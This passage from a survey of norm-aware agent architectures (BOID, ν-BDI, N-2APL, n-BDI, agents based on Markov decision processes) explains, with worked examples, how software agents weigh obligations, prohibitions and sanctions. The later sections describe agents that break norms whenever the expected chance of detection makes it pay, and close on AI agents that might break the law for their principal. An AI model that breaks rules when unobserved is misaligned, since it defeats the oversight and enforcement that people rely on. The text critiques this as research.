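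If both promises have the same priority, the agent builds two extensions. In one, Al does Bob's task and not Chris's. In the other, he does Chris's task, doesn't do Bob's, and tells Bob. A fifth component selects an extension and sends it to the planner. If no feasible plan exists, it tries the next best extension.

The same procedure gives Chisholm's Jones consistent advice while he can still go to help his neighbours. If Jones is a social agent, his extension includes going and telling them he is coming. If he is selfish and wants to stay at home, that desire blocks the obligation to go, and staying at home triggers the rule against telling them. But the selfish extension omits the duty that Jones is neglecting, so a program that should apologise later would have to record the duty elsewhere.

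Choosing between complete extensions remains a problem. Broersen and colleagues suggest several strategies, including choosing at random, preferring extensions with more desires, and preferring those that overlap most with the others, but they say all of them have drawbacks. None of the strategies accounts for how much harm a choice would do. The agent can work out that Al will have to tell Bob, but not how damaging it would be to seem unreliable. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to the rules as further research.

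### A trivial obligation and a vital desire

A fixed order between obligations and desires also ignores how much is at stake in each case. Suppose a delivery robot ought to return an empty crate by five o'clock, but it wants to recharge before its battery runs out in the middle of a road. It has time for only one and has not yet formed an intention to do either. A robot of any social type returns the crate, because it puts every obligation before every desire. A selfish robot recharges, but it would also delay an urgent delivery to top up a nearly full battery.

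Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may prefer some obligations to some desires and some desires to other obligations. They reply that the designer can split a component into smaller ones and rank these separately. The robot's designer could rank vital desires above obligations and ordinary desires below them. If the designer keeps splitting components, every rule eventually gets its own priority.

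The added precision makes the agent harder to design. Splitting desires in two raises the number of realistic orders from six to twenty-four. If each rule has its own priority, then for an agent with twenty obligations and twenty desires, someone has to rank them all in a single list and insert every obligation that arrives while the program is running. Because priorities only rank the rules, ten minor obligations can never together outweigh one desire that ranks above each of them.

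Ranking single rules also undermines the reason for having agent types. Dastani and van der Torre recommend types for applications in which designers can't specify what the agent should do in particular, often unknown, situations. But to rank single rules well, designers have to foresee which rules will clash and what will be at stake. And once single rules are ranked, no one can tell from the label "social" which obligations the agent will put before its desires.

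### Separating motives from goals

BOID turns the conclusions of obligations and desires directly into candidate goals. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg instead represent desires, obligations and norms separately and treat goals as the result of a decision about them. An agent's desires may conflict with one another or be impossible to satisfy, but its goals must be achievable together.

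Dignum and colleagues also distinguish obligations from norms. In their usage, an agent owes an obligation to a particular party, often because of something it has done, such as placing an order. A norm is a more stable rule that belongs to a group or a role, such as the rules for university lecturers.

In their example, a software agent has to buy a book for its owner. It bids on eBay and commits to buying through a broker, El Cheapo, if the broker can get a price under $30. When the owner suddenly needs the book by Monday, the agent also orders it from Amazon. Then it wins the auction, and El Cheapo finds a copy too. The agent now has three obligations to pay, but its owner needs only one copy and can't spend more than $50. The totals below assume that Amazon charges its cancellation fee if the agent buys elsewhere.

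| Seller | Price | Total cost of buying here | Consequence of not buying here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $40 | A $10 fee, which Amazon may waive |
| eBay | $35 | $45 | Damage to the owner's public reputation |
| El Cheapo | $28 | $38 | Some hassle, and a loss of reputation with this broker only |

The agent's desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo. Dignum and colleagues judge that the penalties favour paying Amazon. The agent also has a norm that public commitments take priority when it can't keep all its commitments, and this norm favours eBay.

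Putting obligations before desires wouldn't decide between the three payments, because all of them are obligations. If they had equal priority, a social BOID agent would build three extensions and still have to choose one. The norm about public commitments helps because it ranks the obligations, whereas in BOID the programmer sets the ranking in advance.

Dignum and colleagues propose using preference orderings to decide which desires, obligations and norms become goals, but they offer solutions only for some simple cases. They point out that the right choice can also depend on the future. If the owner doesn't expect to use eBay or El Cheapo again, the obligation to Amazon may prevail. If the agent often trades on eBay and can avoid the cancellation fee, paying eBay may be better.

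Separating goals from desires does not solve the problem of side effects. In many formal models, an agent's goals include whatever it believes must follow from them. Someone who aims to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt would then also have pain as a goal. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, note the same problem for desires, since wanting to go to the dentist doesn't mean wanting the pain. But in BOID the desire to go triggers the belief about pain, and the planner receives an extension that contains both the visit and the pain, with nothing to mark the first as a goal and the second as an unwanted effect.

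### Rules that start from a purpose

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revised the architecture as BOID\* to deal with side effects and with a form of wishful thinking that remains even when beliefs come first. In another of Thomason's examples, an agent wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if some is available. If BOID represents this belief as "have decaf ↪ decaf is available", the desire adds "have decaf" to the extension and the belief rule then adds "decaf is available", so the agent concludes that there is decaf because it wants some.

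The revised architecture, BOID\*, adds abductive rules of the form "in order to achieve a, b is needed", which work backwards from a result to what it requires. The coffee rule becomes "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". This gives the agent a condition to check against its other beliefs before it pursues the desire, without letting it assume that the condition holds.

In BOID\*, obligations and desires always take this backward form, while beliefs and intentions may take either form. The agent first applies forward belief and intention rules to its observations, which gives it provisional goals. It then uses the abductive rules to deliberate about what those goals require and whether to adopt new ones, and adds or removes intentions accordingly. For example, it might reason from wanting dinner to buying pasta, and from buying pasta to going to the supermarket. It can then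 store the plan as forward intentions, starting with the trip to the supermarket.

Abductive rules can also represent the reasons behind a priority. In an example that Pandžić and colleagues adapt from John Horty, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original BOID can get the right result if the programmer ranks helping the child above keeping the promise, but the program contains no reason for that ranking. In BOID\* the rules are "in order not to break promises, meet the friend" and "in order to save a life, help the child", so the agent can compare the two purposes.

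The judgement that saving a life matters more than keeping a promise could settle many conflicts, so the programmer might not have to rank every pair of acts, but someone still has to rank the purposes. Abduction is also uncertain, and Pandžić and colleagues describe a conclusion reached by reversing a default as little more than a guess. For their algorithms, they assume a type of agent that ranks desires below obligations and intentions. With that ranking, the delivery robot would still return its crate and run out of power, unless its programmer had also obliged it to keep its battery charged.

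## Choosing plans under norms

An agent can pursue an acceptable goal in a way that breaks a rule. For example, a commuter may travel to work but may not ride the train without a ticket. BOID applies norms when an agent chooses its goals, and it leaves the choice of actions to a planner. Other architectures apply norms later, when the agent is deciding how to achieve a goal.

A BDI agent chooses a plan from its library and fills in the plan's variables, such as the area to which it will evacuate people. Meneguzzi and colleagues call the result a plan option. A norm may be a reason to avoid a whole plan, a single action in it, or only certain values of its variables. An agent whose architecture cannot distinguish these cases may give up more options than the norm requires.

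### Labelling forbidden actions

Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) designed *NoA*, an architecture in which obligations motivate an agent to act, prohibitions restrict its actions, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. They applied it to automated business transactions, where trust depends on the agents carrying out contracts correctly.

A NoA agent keeps forbidden actions among its options. As *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* explains, the agent labels each candidate action with the relevant norms it would fulfil or violate. Suppose one contract obliges the agent to deliver goods by Friday and another forbids it to use a certain carrier. The label on "ship with this carrier" would show that the action fulfils the obligation and violates the prohibition. The agent can then use that carrier anyway or look for another.

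Labelling leaves every option available, but the agent needs another rule to decide when a forbidden action is worth taking. There is also little evidence for NoA. Meneguzzi and colleagues reviewed Martin Kollingbaum's 2005 doctoral thesis on the architecture and found only small examples, such as a program that stacks blocks. They found no reported tests and no guarantee that the procedures always finish or give correct results.

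### Suppressing plans and adding new ones

In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck took a stricter approach with Normative AgentSpeak(L), an extension of a BDI programming language. Their agent scans its plan library. When a prohibition becomes active, the agent suppresses the plans that would violate it, and when an obligation becomes active, the agent adds a plan to fulfil it. These changes depend on the norm's activation and expiry conditions. The rest of the interpreter can work as before because it uses only the edited library.

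The agent may ignore a norm when it first receives it. Once it has accepted the norm, however, it can no longer choose the forbidden plans, even if one of them is the only way to reach an important goal. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues conclude in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that this system gives an agent no way to decide to violate a norm.

Suppression is also coarse because, as Meneguzzi and colleagues report, a norm in this language can refer only to one exact instance of a plan or to all its instances. To keep evacuees out of unsafe areas during a flood, a designer would have to suppress the whole evacuation plan or list each forbidden instance separately. The researchers consider this a serious obstacle to wider use of the system.

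### Restricting the values in a plan

ν-BDI was a response to this problem. An early version, which Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, describe, annotates each step of a plan with the constraints from the active norms. If emergency services must come from areas 2 to 4, the agent attaches 2 ≤ Z ≤ 4 to the step that deploys them from area Z. If it must not evacuate people into area 2, it attaches Y ≠ 2 to the step that moves them to area Y. It then gathers the constraints for the whole plan, so that it can check whether any values satisfy all of them before it takes the first step.

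The method takes little computation, since the work grows with the number of plans multiplied by the number of steps and active norms. But the rule for negating prohibitions appears to be wrong. A ban on positions from 100 to 500 has two parts, X ≥ 100 and X ≤ 500. The rule negates each part and requires both results to hold, so X would have to be below 100 and above 500 at once. The agent would then find no acceptable position, although it should accept any position outside the range.

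Annotating a plan in advance also misses norms that the plan will activate. In the flood scenario, the prohibition on evacuating people into area 2 becomes active only when the agent isolates area 1, so before the plan starts the agent has no active prohibition to attach to the evacuation step.

### Simulating the flood plan

In the 2015 version by Meneguzzi and colleagues, the agent simulates each option on a working copy of its beliefs. At the start, John and Mary are in area 1, Susan is in area 2, and Lee, the only emergency worker, is in area 3. If the agent evacuates to area 2 and deploys from area 3, the simulation runs as follows.

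1. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. This activates the prohibition on evacuating people into area 2.
2. The evacuation moves John and Mary to area 2, and the agent records a violation. Area 1 is now clear, which activates the obligation to deploy emergency services from area 2, 3 or 4.
3. The deployment moves Lee to area 1, and the agent records that it has fulfilled the obligation. Area 1 is now secure and area 2 is safe again, so both norms expire.

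The agent then calculates a score for the option:

score = value of the goals achieved + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

In the example, Meneguzzi and colleagues set the value of the goals to 0 and both weights to 1. This gives the six options the following scores.

| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to deploy from nearby | Score |
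|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the one option that complies with both norms. It keeps the other five as options, so it could choose one of them under a different set of values.

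That matters here because the winning option leaves Lee in area 3. The designer could give extra value to an option that secures area 1. With the scores in the table, a bonus of more than 2 points would make the agent send Lee from area 3 and evacuate people into area 2, knowingly violating the prohibition.

Some of the scores also conflict with the paper's definitions. An obligation counts as violated only when it expires unfulfilled, and this one expires when area 1 is secure. A deployment from area 5, which has no emergency workers, doesn't secure area 1, so the obligation should still be pending at the end of the plan. Correcting this changes some scores but not which plan is chosen.

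### When every option violates a norm

Suppose area 3 is also at high risk, so the plan cannot use it. Three options remain, and none complies with both norms. The agent can evacuate to area 2 and deploy from area 4 (score 0), evacuate to area 2 and deploy from area 5 (score −2), or evacuate to area 4 and deploy from area 5 (score 0).

Of the two options with a score of 0, one sends people into an unsafe area and the other brings emergency workers from too far away. The formula treats these as equally bad because it applies the same violation weight to every norm. A designer could give each norm its own weight, but would then have to decide how serious each violation is.

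In both papers, Meneguzzi and colleagues say that their agent can violate norms selectively and incrementally when it cannot otherwise reach its goal. Neither paper gives a procedure for relaxing norms one at a time. The agent scores the options and takes the best. However, they mention limiting the number of violations, which could be turned into such a procedure. The agent would start with a limit of zero and raise it by one at a time until at least one option qualified. In this case, it would stop at one violation and still have to choose between the two tied options.

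The same formula can make the agent strict. If the designer sets the value of all goals and the fulfilment weight to 0, any violation makes the score negative. The agent can then reject an option at the first violation without simulating the rest of it. Such an agent never knowingly violates a norm, but it fails to reach any goal that requires a violation.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Meneguzzi and colleagues prove three propositions about ν-BDI. Proposition 1 states that a simulated action adds or removes only facts with no unfilled variables, such as "John is in area 2". Propositions 2 and 3 confirm that fulfilling an obligation or violating a prohibition can't be undone. These results support the agent's record-keeping, but they don't show that it chooses good plans or chooses them quickly.

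The paper's evidence on speed is weak. Meneguzzi and colleagues say they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical emergency evacuation, and claim that algorithmic analysis and empirical testing show that reasoning about norms takes a reasonable amount of computation. But they report no experimental design, number of trials, running times or comparison with another system, and they leave a detailed analysis of the added complexity for future work.

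The flood plan gives some idea of how the amount of simulation could grow. With five areas, one of them at high risk, the agent has six options. With 101 areas it would have 4,950, and simulating three actions for each would take 14,850 steps, with the norms checked after every step. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest simulating identical steps only once. The agent would then simulate one isolation, 99 evacuations and 4,950 deployments, or 5,050 steps in all, about a third as many. The number of options would still grow roughly with the square of the number of areas.

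### Plans that need an extra step

An agent cannot comply with a norm by choosing among its existing options if none of them includes what the norm requires. Winikoff and colleagues use the example of a commuter agent whose public transport plan is to go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives and get off. Passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. No choice of train or station will make the plan comply, because it has no step for buying a ticket.

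Their solution turns the norm into a goal with three plans. One violates the norm by doing nothing, one complies by buying a ticket, and one covers people to whom the norm does not apply. The programmer links the public transport plan to this goal at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. This can be at the start of the journey if tickets are available online, but must be later if only the station sells them. The agent chooses among the three plans by comparing their consequences. It also considers these consequences when deciding how to travel, so the price of a ticket may lead it to drive instead.

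Winikoff and colleagues implemented this in Jason, a widely used BDI language, without changing the language. The programmer still has to work out where each norm affects the agent's plans and add the links by hand. They demonstrated it on one commuting scenario with some variations, and left measuring the run-time overhead for future work.

A planner can build a sequence of actions from scratch, so it doesn't need prepared links. Given a description of each action's conditions and effects, it searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. If the listed effects of buying a ticket include the passenger having a valid one, the planner can add that step even if no programmer foresaw the problem.

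In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) built an agent that takes norms into account while it generates plans. She translated norms into temporal logic, which describes how facts hold over time, and then into a form a planner can use. In one version, the norms constrain the sequence of states a plan passes through, and in the other, they become part of the planner's description of the world. She connected the approach to the BDI language 2APL and demonstrated it with a scenario based on traffic laws.

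Planning can also account for repairs after a violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe earlier work by Panagiotidi and others in which violating one norm can activate another that requires repairing the damage. The planner tries to reach its goal while leaving as few violations as possible unrepaired. A plan that breaks a rule and includes a repair can therefore be better than one that breaks the same rule without a repair.

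The drawback of this kind of planning is the size of the search. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that the planning problem is NP-complete in some domains, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows very quickly with the size of the problem. ν-BDI has less to search because it looks ahead only to the end of a prepared plan, but it cannot find a compliant sequence of actions that isn't already in its library.

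### When the agent's predictions are wrong

Both ν-BDI and the planners require a description of each action's effects. Most BDI interpreters do not store this information; they send an action to the environment and detect its effects afterwards. For ν-BDI, a programmer has to specify the effects of every action in the plan library. Winikoff and colleagues call this a significant additional requirement and doubt that the benefit of finding the links automatically would justify it.

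An agent that doesn't know the effects of its actions has trouble with norms that forbid a state. To avoid being on a train without a ticket, it must know which actions would put it there. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action of boarding without a ticket instead. They acknowledge that the two norms are not equivalent. For example, a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey has obeyed the boarding rule but is still on the train without a valid ticket.

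ν-BDI also assumes that actions always succeed. Meneguzzi and colleagues explain that existing BDI architectures have no probabilistic model of failure, so their agent judges plans by the intended effects. Suppose it can send a rescue crew over a bridge with a 50% chance of success or by road with a 95% chance, and it will violate an obligation if the crew doesn't arrive. With a weight of 1 for fulfilment and violation, ν-BDI gives both plans a score of 1. Their expected scores are 0 for the bridge and 0.9 for the road.

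Other agents can make a prediction wrong even when every action succeeds. Suppose the flood agent has chosen to evacuate people to area 3, and then another agent isolates area 2. Area 3 is now unsafe, so evacuating people into it is forbidden. The agent updates its norms on the next cycle, but its published procedure executes the next step of a plan without checking the norms again. It would carry out the evacuation even though its database contained the new prohibition. The constraints in the early version of ν-BDI could help because they let the agent check each step just before taking it.

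### Norms that apply to a degree

*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, presents n-BDI, an architecture distinct from ν-BDI in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions have degrees between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a firefighter must abort a rescue if it becomes too risky, but cannot be certain that it has. With yes-or-no beliefs, the agent would need a cutoff for "risky", and a tiny change near the cutoff could switch the obligation on or off.

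In n-BDI, the firefighter believes to degree 0.5 that the rescue is risky. It believes that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it aborts and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it continues. It wants both outcomes to the maximum degree of 1. Unlike a ν-BDI agent, it can therefore represent that an action may fail to achieve the desired result.

The norm also has a degree of importance, which Criado and colleagues call its salience. Three experts rate the rule about aborting at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives each expert a reliability of 1 minus the average distance between that expert's rating and the other two, which gives 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675. Multiplying each rating by its expert's reliability gives 0.525, 0.085 and 0.54, which add up to 1.15. Dividing this by the sum of the reliabilities, 1.8, gives a salience of about 0.64.

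The simple average would be about 0.58, so the weighting reduces the influence of the expert who disagrees. For this rescue, the norm's relevance is 0.32, its salience of 0.64 multiplied by the 0.5 degree of belief that the rescue is risky. The agent uses separate rules to decide which active norms to obey and adds these to its desires. It then forms intentions from its beliefs and desires.

A minor rule that certainly applies and a vital rule that probably does not could both have a relevance of 0.32. A firefighter agent might want to ignore the minor rule but check the building again before dismissing the vital one. To do so, it would have to consider salience and belief separately.

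The agent also depends on numbers that people must supply. Criado and colleagues assume that experts can estimate a norm's salience, and their method treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. If only one of three experts has heard that a rule is no longer in force, the agent gives that expert less weight than the other two. Meneguzzi and colleagues object more broadly to MaNEA, a related architecture by Criado and others. They argue that designers would struggle to set the probabilities, salience and relevance correctly, and that the combined effect of these numbers may be unpredictable.

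## Sanctions and the decision to violate

A ν-BDI agent counts the norms that a plan would break and gives each violation the same weight, regardless of the consequences for the agent. Other norm-aware agents consider these consequences and comply when they would lose more than they would gain from a violation. Their designers need a way to compare penalties with goals and to account for penalties that may never be imposed.

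### Kinds of sanction

Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation of an expectation or to compliance with it. By this definition, a reward is also a sanction, such as when a conference waives the registration fee for punctual reviewers. Most programs for norm-aware agents, however, deal only with punishment.

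Sanctions differ in what they take away. A material sanction deprives the agent of something it has or hoped to get, such as money or a fair hearing for its paper. A reputational sanction lowers other agents' opinion of it, which affects how they treat it later. Exclusion stops it from taking part. A blacklist damages a reviewer's reputation if other conferences read it, and excludes the reviewer if the organisers stop inviting anyone on it.

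*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses several kinds of sanction in a control program for myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yogurt. The norms require each bottle to contain the right liquid in the right amount. If a valve agent's record falls too low, it must correct its estimate of the flow rate, and after three violations in a row it must run a cleaning procedure. After five, the agent in charge of the plant stops sending orders to the filling station and asks a person to repair it.

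Some sanctions can work on an agent that never considers them, although deterrence requires an agent that does. A valve agent that underfills bottles because dried yogurt has clogged its valve hasn't decided to break a rule. Cleaning the valve is hardly a threat to the agent, but it removes the cause of the violation. Similarly, excluding a station protects customers even if the station's agent is indifferent to losing orders.

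Yan and colleagues also write sanctions as separate rules. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, a sanction rule fines her unless she is in an emergency. A second norm obliges Bob to collect the fine within two seconds, and if he doesn't, another rule calls for his removal from the system. Conference organisers could use an emergency exception like Alice's to excuse a reviewer with a family emergency. In N-2APL, the sanction is part of the norm and follows a missed deadline whatever the reason.

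The interpreter only records that Alice owes a fine, so if Bob does nothing, she keeps her money.

### One ranking for goals and sanctions

In N-2APL, the programmer supplies a single ranking of the agent's goals and the sanctions it might face. Each obligation or prohibition takes the priority of its sanction. For an agent that reviews papers, the ranking might put dealing with a family emergency first, avoiding a major conference's blacklist second, and avoiding a workshop's blacklist third. If the programmer ranks every sanction above every goal, the result is a social agent like BOID's.

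The ranking is ordinal, so it gives the order of the items but not the distances between them. Alechina and colleagues add the strong assumption that achieving one higher-priority goal, or avoiding one higher-priority sanction, is always better than achieving or avoiding any number of lower-priority ones. One late conference review is then worse than any number of late workshop reviews, a comparison they had doubted an agent could make. Someone who is unsure whether two late workshop reviews are worse than one late conference review might still be sure that fifty would be.

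To use the ranking, the agent has to know which of its plans it can complete. Each rule in its plan library includes the time the plan takes, which Alechina and colleagues assume is fixed and known in advance. Some plans are atomic, which here means that the agent can't carry out two of them at once. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it needs the agent's full attention, but the agent can review a paper while eating a sandwich on a train. A set of plans is feasible if it meets these conditions:

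- Every plan finishes by its deadline.
- No two atomic plans overlap.
- No atomic plan interrupts another that is already running.

The agent then commits to a feasible set that is preference-maximal, which means the agent has a good enough reason for every plan it leaves out. It may leave out a plan because the plan couldn't meet its deadline even on its own, clashes with chosen plans that all matter at least as much, or would violate a prohibition that matters at least as much as the plan's goal.

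### Scheduling an emergency and two reviews

The scheduling algorithm considers plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps the atomic plans it has accepted in order of deadline, and accepts a new one only if every plan would still finish on time. Take a reviewer with three atomic plans at hour 0:

| Plan | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | Highest | 2 hours | Hour 3 |
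| Write the important review | Middle | 3 hours | Hour 6 |
| Write the minor review | Lowest | 3 hours | Hour 7 |

1. The scheduler places the emergency from hour 0 to hour 2, an hour before its deadline.
2. The important review is due after the emergency, so the scheduler places it next, from hour 2 to hour 5. Both plans finish on time.
3. The minor review is due last, so it would run from hour 5 to hour 8. That is an hour late, so the scheduler drops it.

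The three plans need eight hours and the last deadline is at hour 7, so the agent can't complete them all in time. It accepts the minor sanction at the start and spends no time on a review it can't finish, but it keeps the obligation among its goals. If the emergency takes only one hour, the remaining six are exactly enough for both reviews, and the agent can take up the dropped review again.

Priority determines which review the agent drops, while the deadlines only determine the order of work. If the review due at hour 7 carried the heavier sanction, the scheduler would consider it second and place it from hour 2 to hour 5. It would then try to put the other review first, because that one is due earlier. This would delay the more important review's finish to hour 8, so the scheduler would drop the earlier one. The published pseudocode needs a small fix here, because it changes the accepted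 review's start time before checking the deadlines and doesn't restore it when the check fails. As written, it would start the accepted review at hour 5 and finish it late.

The agent may also have a quicker plan that breaks a rule. Suppose it could pass the minor review to a student, who would finish it in an hour, at hour 6, but the workshop forbids showing papers to outsiders and removes offenders from its committee. The scheduler compares the priority of the plan with that of the prohibition. If the reviewer cares more about its committee seat than about the blacklist, the scheduler rejects the plan. If the reviewer cares more about the blacklist, or equally about both, the scheduler accepts it, and the agent deliberately breaks the confidentiality rule.

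When a plan would violate several prohibitions, the scheduler checks only the most important one. A plan that breaks ten minor rules passes as easily as a plan that breaks one of them, even though the agent will incur ten sanctions.

### What the theorems prove

A more demanding agent would look for an optimal set of plans, meaning a feasible set with the greatest utility. This is measured by the total priority of the plans if priorities are numerical, or by the number of high-priority plans if they are ranked. Alechina and colleagues call an agent that always commits to an optimal set "perfectly norm-aware rational". Their first theorem is that no such agent can have a tractable deliberation procedure, one whose running time stays manageable as the number of plans grows.

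The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. If all the reviews are due at the same time, the hours left are the bag's capacity. Each review is an item whose size is the hours it takes and whose value is the sanction avoided by completing it. Twenty reviews have more than a million possible combinations. Algorithms can skip many of them, but the problem is NP-complete, as planning is in some domains.

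N-2APL agents meet the weaker standard of committing to a preference-maximal set. By the second theorem, the scheduler always finds such a set, and its deliberation is tractable. Alechina and colleagues give a running time that is quadratic in the number of plans. With twenty atomic plans, the scheduler has at most 190 pairs to compare.

The weaker standard can lead to unnecessary sanctions. For example, a reviewer might have six hours to write three reviews of equal priority, one taking five hours and the other two three hours each. The optimal choice is to write the two shorter reviews and incur one sanction. But if the scheduler considers the long review first, it accepts that one and does not have enough time left for either of the others. The agent then incurs two sanctions, and its schedule still counts as preference-maximal because each omitted review clashes with one of equal priority.

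The third theorem is about prohibitions that expire at a set time. In N-2APL a prohibition lasts indefinitely, so a plan that would violate it is either worth the sanction or not. If the prohibition expires, the agent can also wait, and this makes scheduling much harder. Say an agent needs an hour to publish results by hour 2 but may not do so before hour 1. It also has a three-hour review due at hour 5. If it starts the review immediately, it is busy until hour 3 and misses the publishing deadline. To meet both deadlines without violating the prohibition, it has to do nothing for the first hour, publish during the second, and then write the review.

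An agent with many such plans has to decide when to leave gaps as well as what to do next. This is a known scheduling problem that is strongly NP-complete, and Alechina and colleagues conclude that even the weaker standard becomes intractable. N-2APL therefore leaves out a common kind of norm, such as the three-unit ban on building shelters in the earthquake scenario.

The remaining theorems justify other restrictions in the language. For example, a plan can't contain an atomic part in the middle, because the agent would have to work out when it would reach that part to schedule it with the others. An agent that doesn't know how long each part takes may commit to plans it later has to abandon, while one that does know faces the same hard scheduling problem as with expiring prohibitions.

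### Adding up goals and penalties

Shams and colleagues score goals and penalties on one numerical scale. The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for the norms it violates. In their earthquake scenario, running a hospital has a value of 25 and organising a survivors' camp has a value of 18, while each violation of the shelter rule carries a penalty of 5. Their program finds three plans.

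| Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | Two, both of the shelter rule | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses the plan worth 43, which breaks no rules. If this plan were unavailable, it would choose the one worth 33 and violate the shelter rule twice to organise the camp. It would accept three violations for the camp, whose penalties total 15, but not four, whose penalties total 20. An ordinal ranking cannot set such a limit, because an N-2APL agent would accept any number of violations if it ranked the camp above the penalty, and none if it ranked the camp below it.

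The scenario is a weak test, though. The agent has to evacuate and secure the area before it can build, which takes eight time units, and the three-unit ban has expired by then. The plan worth 33 breaks the rule only because the agent detects shocks again shortly before building. The paper's definitions also make the camp impossible to build. Evacuation requires a detected shock, building a shelter requires that there is none, and no action removes the record of a shock. The program that produced the three plans omits the no-shock requirement for building.

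Shams and colleagues prove that their program returns only valid plans and can find all of them, and they describe it as a proof of concept. Because the program looks for the plan with the highest total, it still faces the difficulty in Alechina and colleagues' first theorem. It also subtracts every penalty in full, as if the authorities noticed and punished every violation.

### The chance of getting caught

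Moser Fagundes, Holger Billhardt and Sascha Ossowski dropped this assumption in 2010 with agents based on Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models choice over time by listing the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards the agent receives. The agent looks for a policy, a choice of action for every state, with the highest expected total reward.

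As Yan and colleagues describe these agents, the enforcers observe the system imperfectly and impose a cost only when they detect a violation. The agent compares the expected utility of complying with that of violating, including both the cost of the sanction and the probability of detection. In a single decision, it violates the norm if

gain from violating > probability of the sanction × cost of the sanction.

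For a train passenger, the gain might be the $3 saved by not buying a ticket. The table shows what happens if the fine is $60.

| Chance of paying the fine | Expected cost | Decision | Smallest fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.00 | Buy a ticket | $30 |
| 4% | $2.40 | Ride without one | $75 |
| 1% | $0.60 | Ride without one | $300 |
| 0% | $0 | Ride without one | None |

The first column gives the chance that a violation is detected and then sanctioned. If inspectors catch 10% of passengers without tickets but collect only 40% of the fines, the chance of paying a fine is 4%. The agent has to rely on its own estimate of this chance, so a passenger who overestimates the number of inspectors may buy a ticket when it would be cheaper not to.

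A model that covers future states can also account for exclusion. Suppose the railway bans offenders as well as fining them, and losing access to trains would cost the passenger $200. At a 4% chance of being caught, the expected cost of not buying a ticket rises from $2.40 to 4% of $260, or $10.40. The passenger now buys a ticket, even though the railway hasn't hired more inspectors.

An N-2APL agent can't make this calculation because it has neither a probability of being sanctioned nor a numerical value for the sanction. Alechina and colleagues assume that a missed obligation is always sanctioned, so their agent would write its review even if the organisers never checked who was late.

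### The objection that sanctions become prices

An agent that decides in this way seems to misunderstand what norms are for. The objection can be set out in steps:

1. The agent complies only if it expects a violation to cost at least as much as it gains.
2. The expected cost is the probability of the sanction multiplied by its size.
3. If nobody can detect the violation, the probability is zero.
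4. The agent therefore violates any norm whenever it would gain by doing so and nobody can detect it.
5. People who make norms generally want others to follow them whether or not anyone is watching.
6. The agent therefore treats norms as a price list, and it fails to do what their makers want.

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that anyone who wants to understand the law should view it as a bad man would, caring only about the material consequences of breaking it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later objected that this ignores people who take what he called the internal point of view, treating a rule itself as a reason to act and to criticise those who break it.

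Steps 2 to 4 accurately describe the agents based on Markov decision processes. The objection does not apply to N-2APL agents, but only because they assume that every sanction is certain. If a programmer gave one a probability of detection and numerical penalties, the objection would apply to it too.

A designer can avoid step 1 by making the agent value compliance in itself. If the passenger values having a valid ticket at $1, riding without one at a 4% risk of being caught costs it $3.40, so it pays the $3 fare. But when there are no inspectors, the value has to exceed $3, and on a longer journey with a $20 fare it has to exceed $20. The agent therefore still violates the norm when the gain is large enough. Ranking all obligations above all goals prevents this, but it brings back the problem of the delivery robot that returns an empty crate while its battery runs out.

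Step 5 is not true of every norm. Conference organisers would probably rather lose a review than have someone neglect a family emergency to write it, and a sanction that works as a price allows for this. If a late review does $50 worth of harm and the organisers always notice, a $50 penalty leads the agent to be late only when it gains more than the conference loses. If they notice only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be $200. The organisers must know the harm and the detection rate to set the penalty, and the agent must be able to pay it. The reply fails for norms against fraud or assault, because these norms are meant to prevent the act rather than charge for it.

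Better monitoring and heavier penalties make undetected violations rarer or less attractive. Neither works where detection is impossible or there is no one to punish, and monitors also have limits.

### Agents that follow the law by design

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* designing some agents not to make this calculation. They focus on AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent works for a person or organisation, its principal, and is loyal if it consistently follows the principal's instructions for the principal's benefit. The designer still has to decide what a loyal agent does when it could help its principal by breaking the law.

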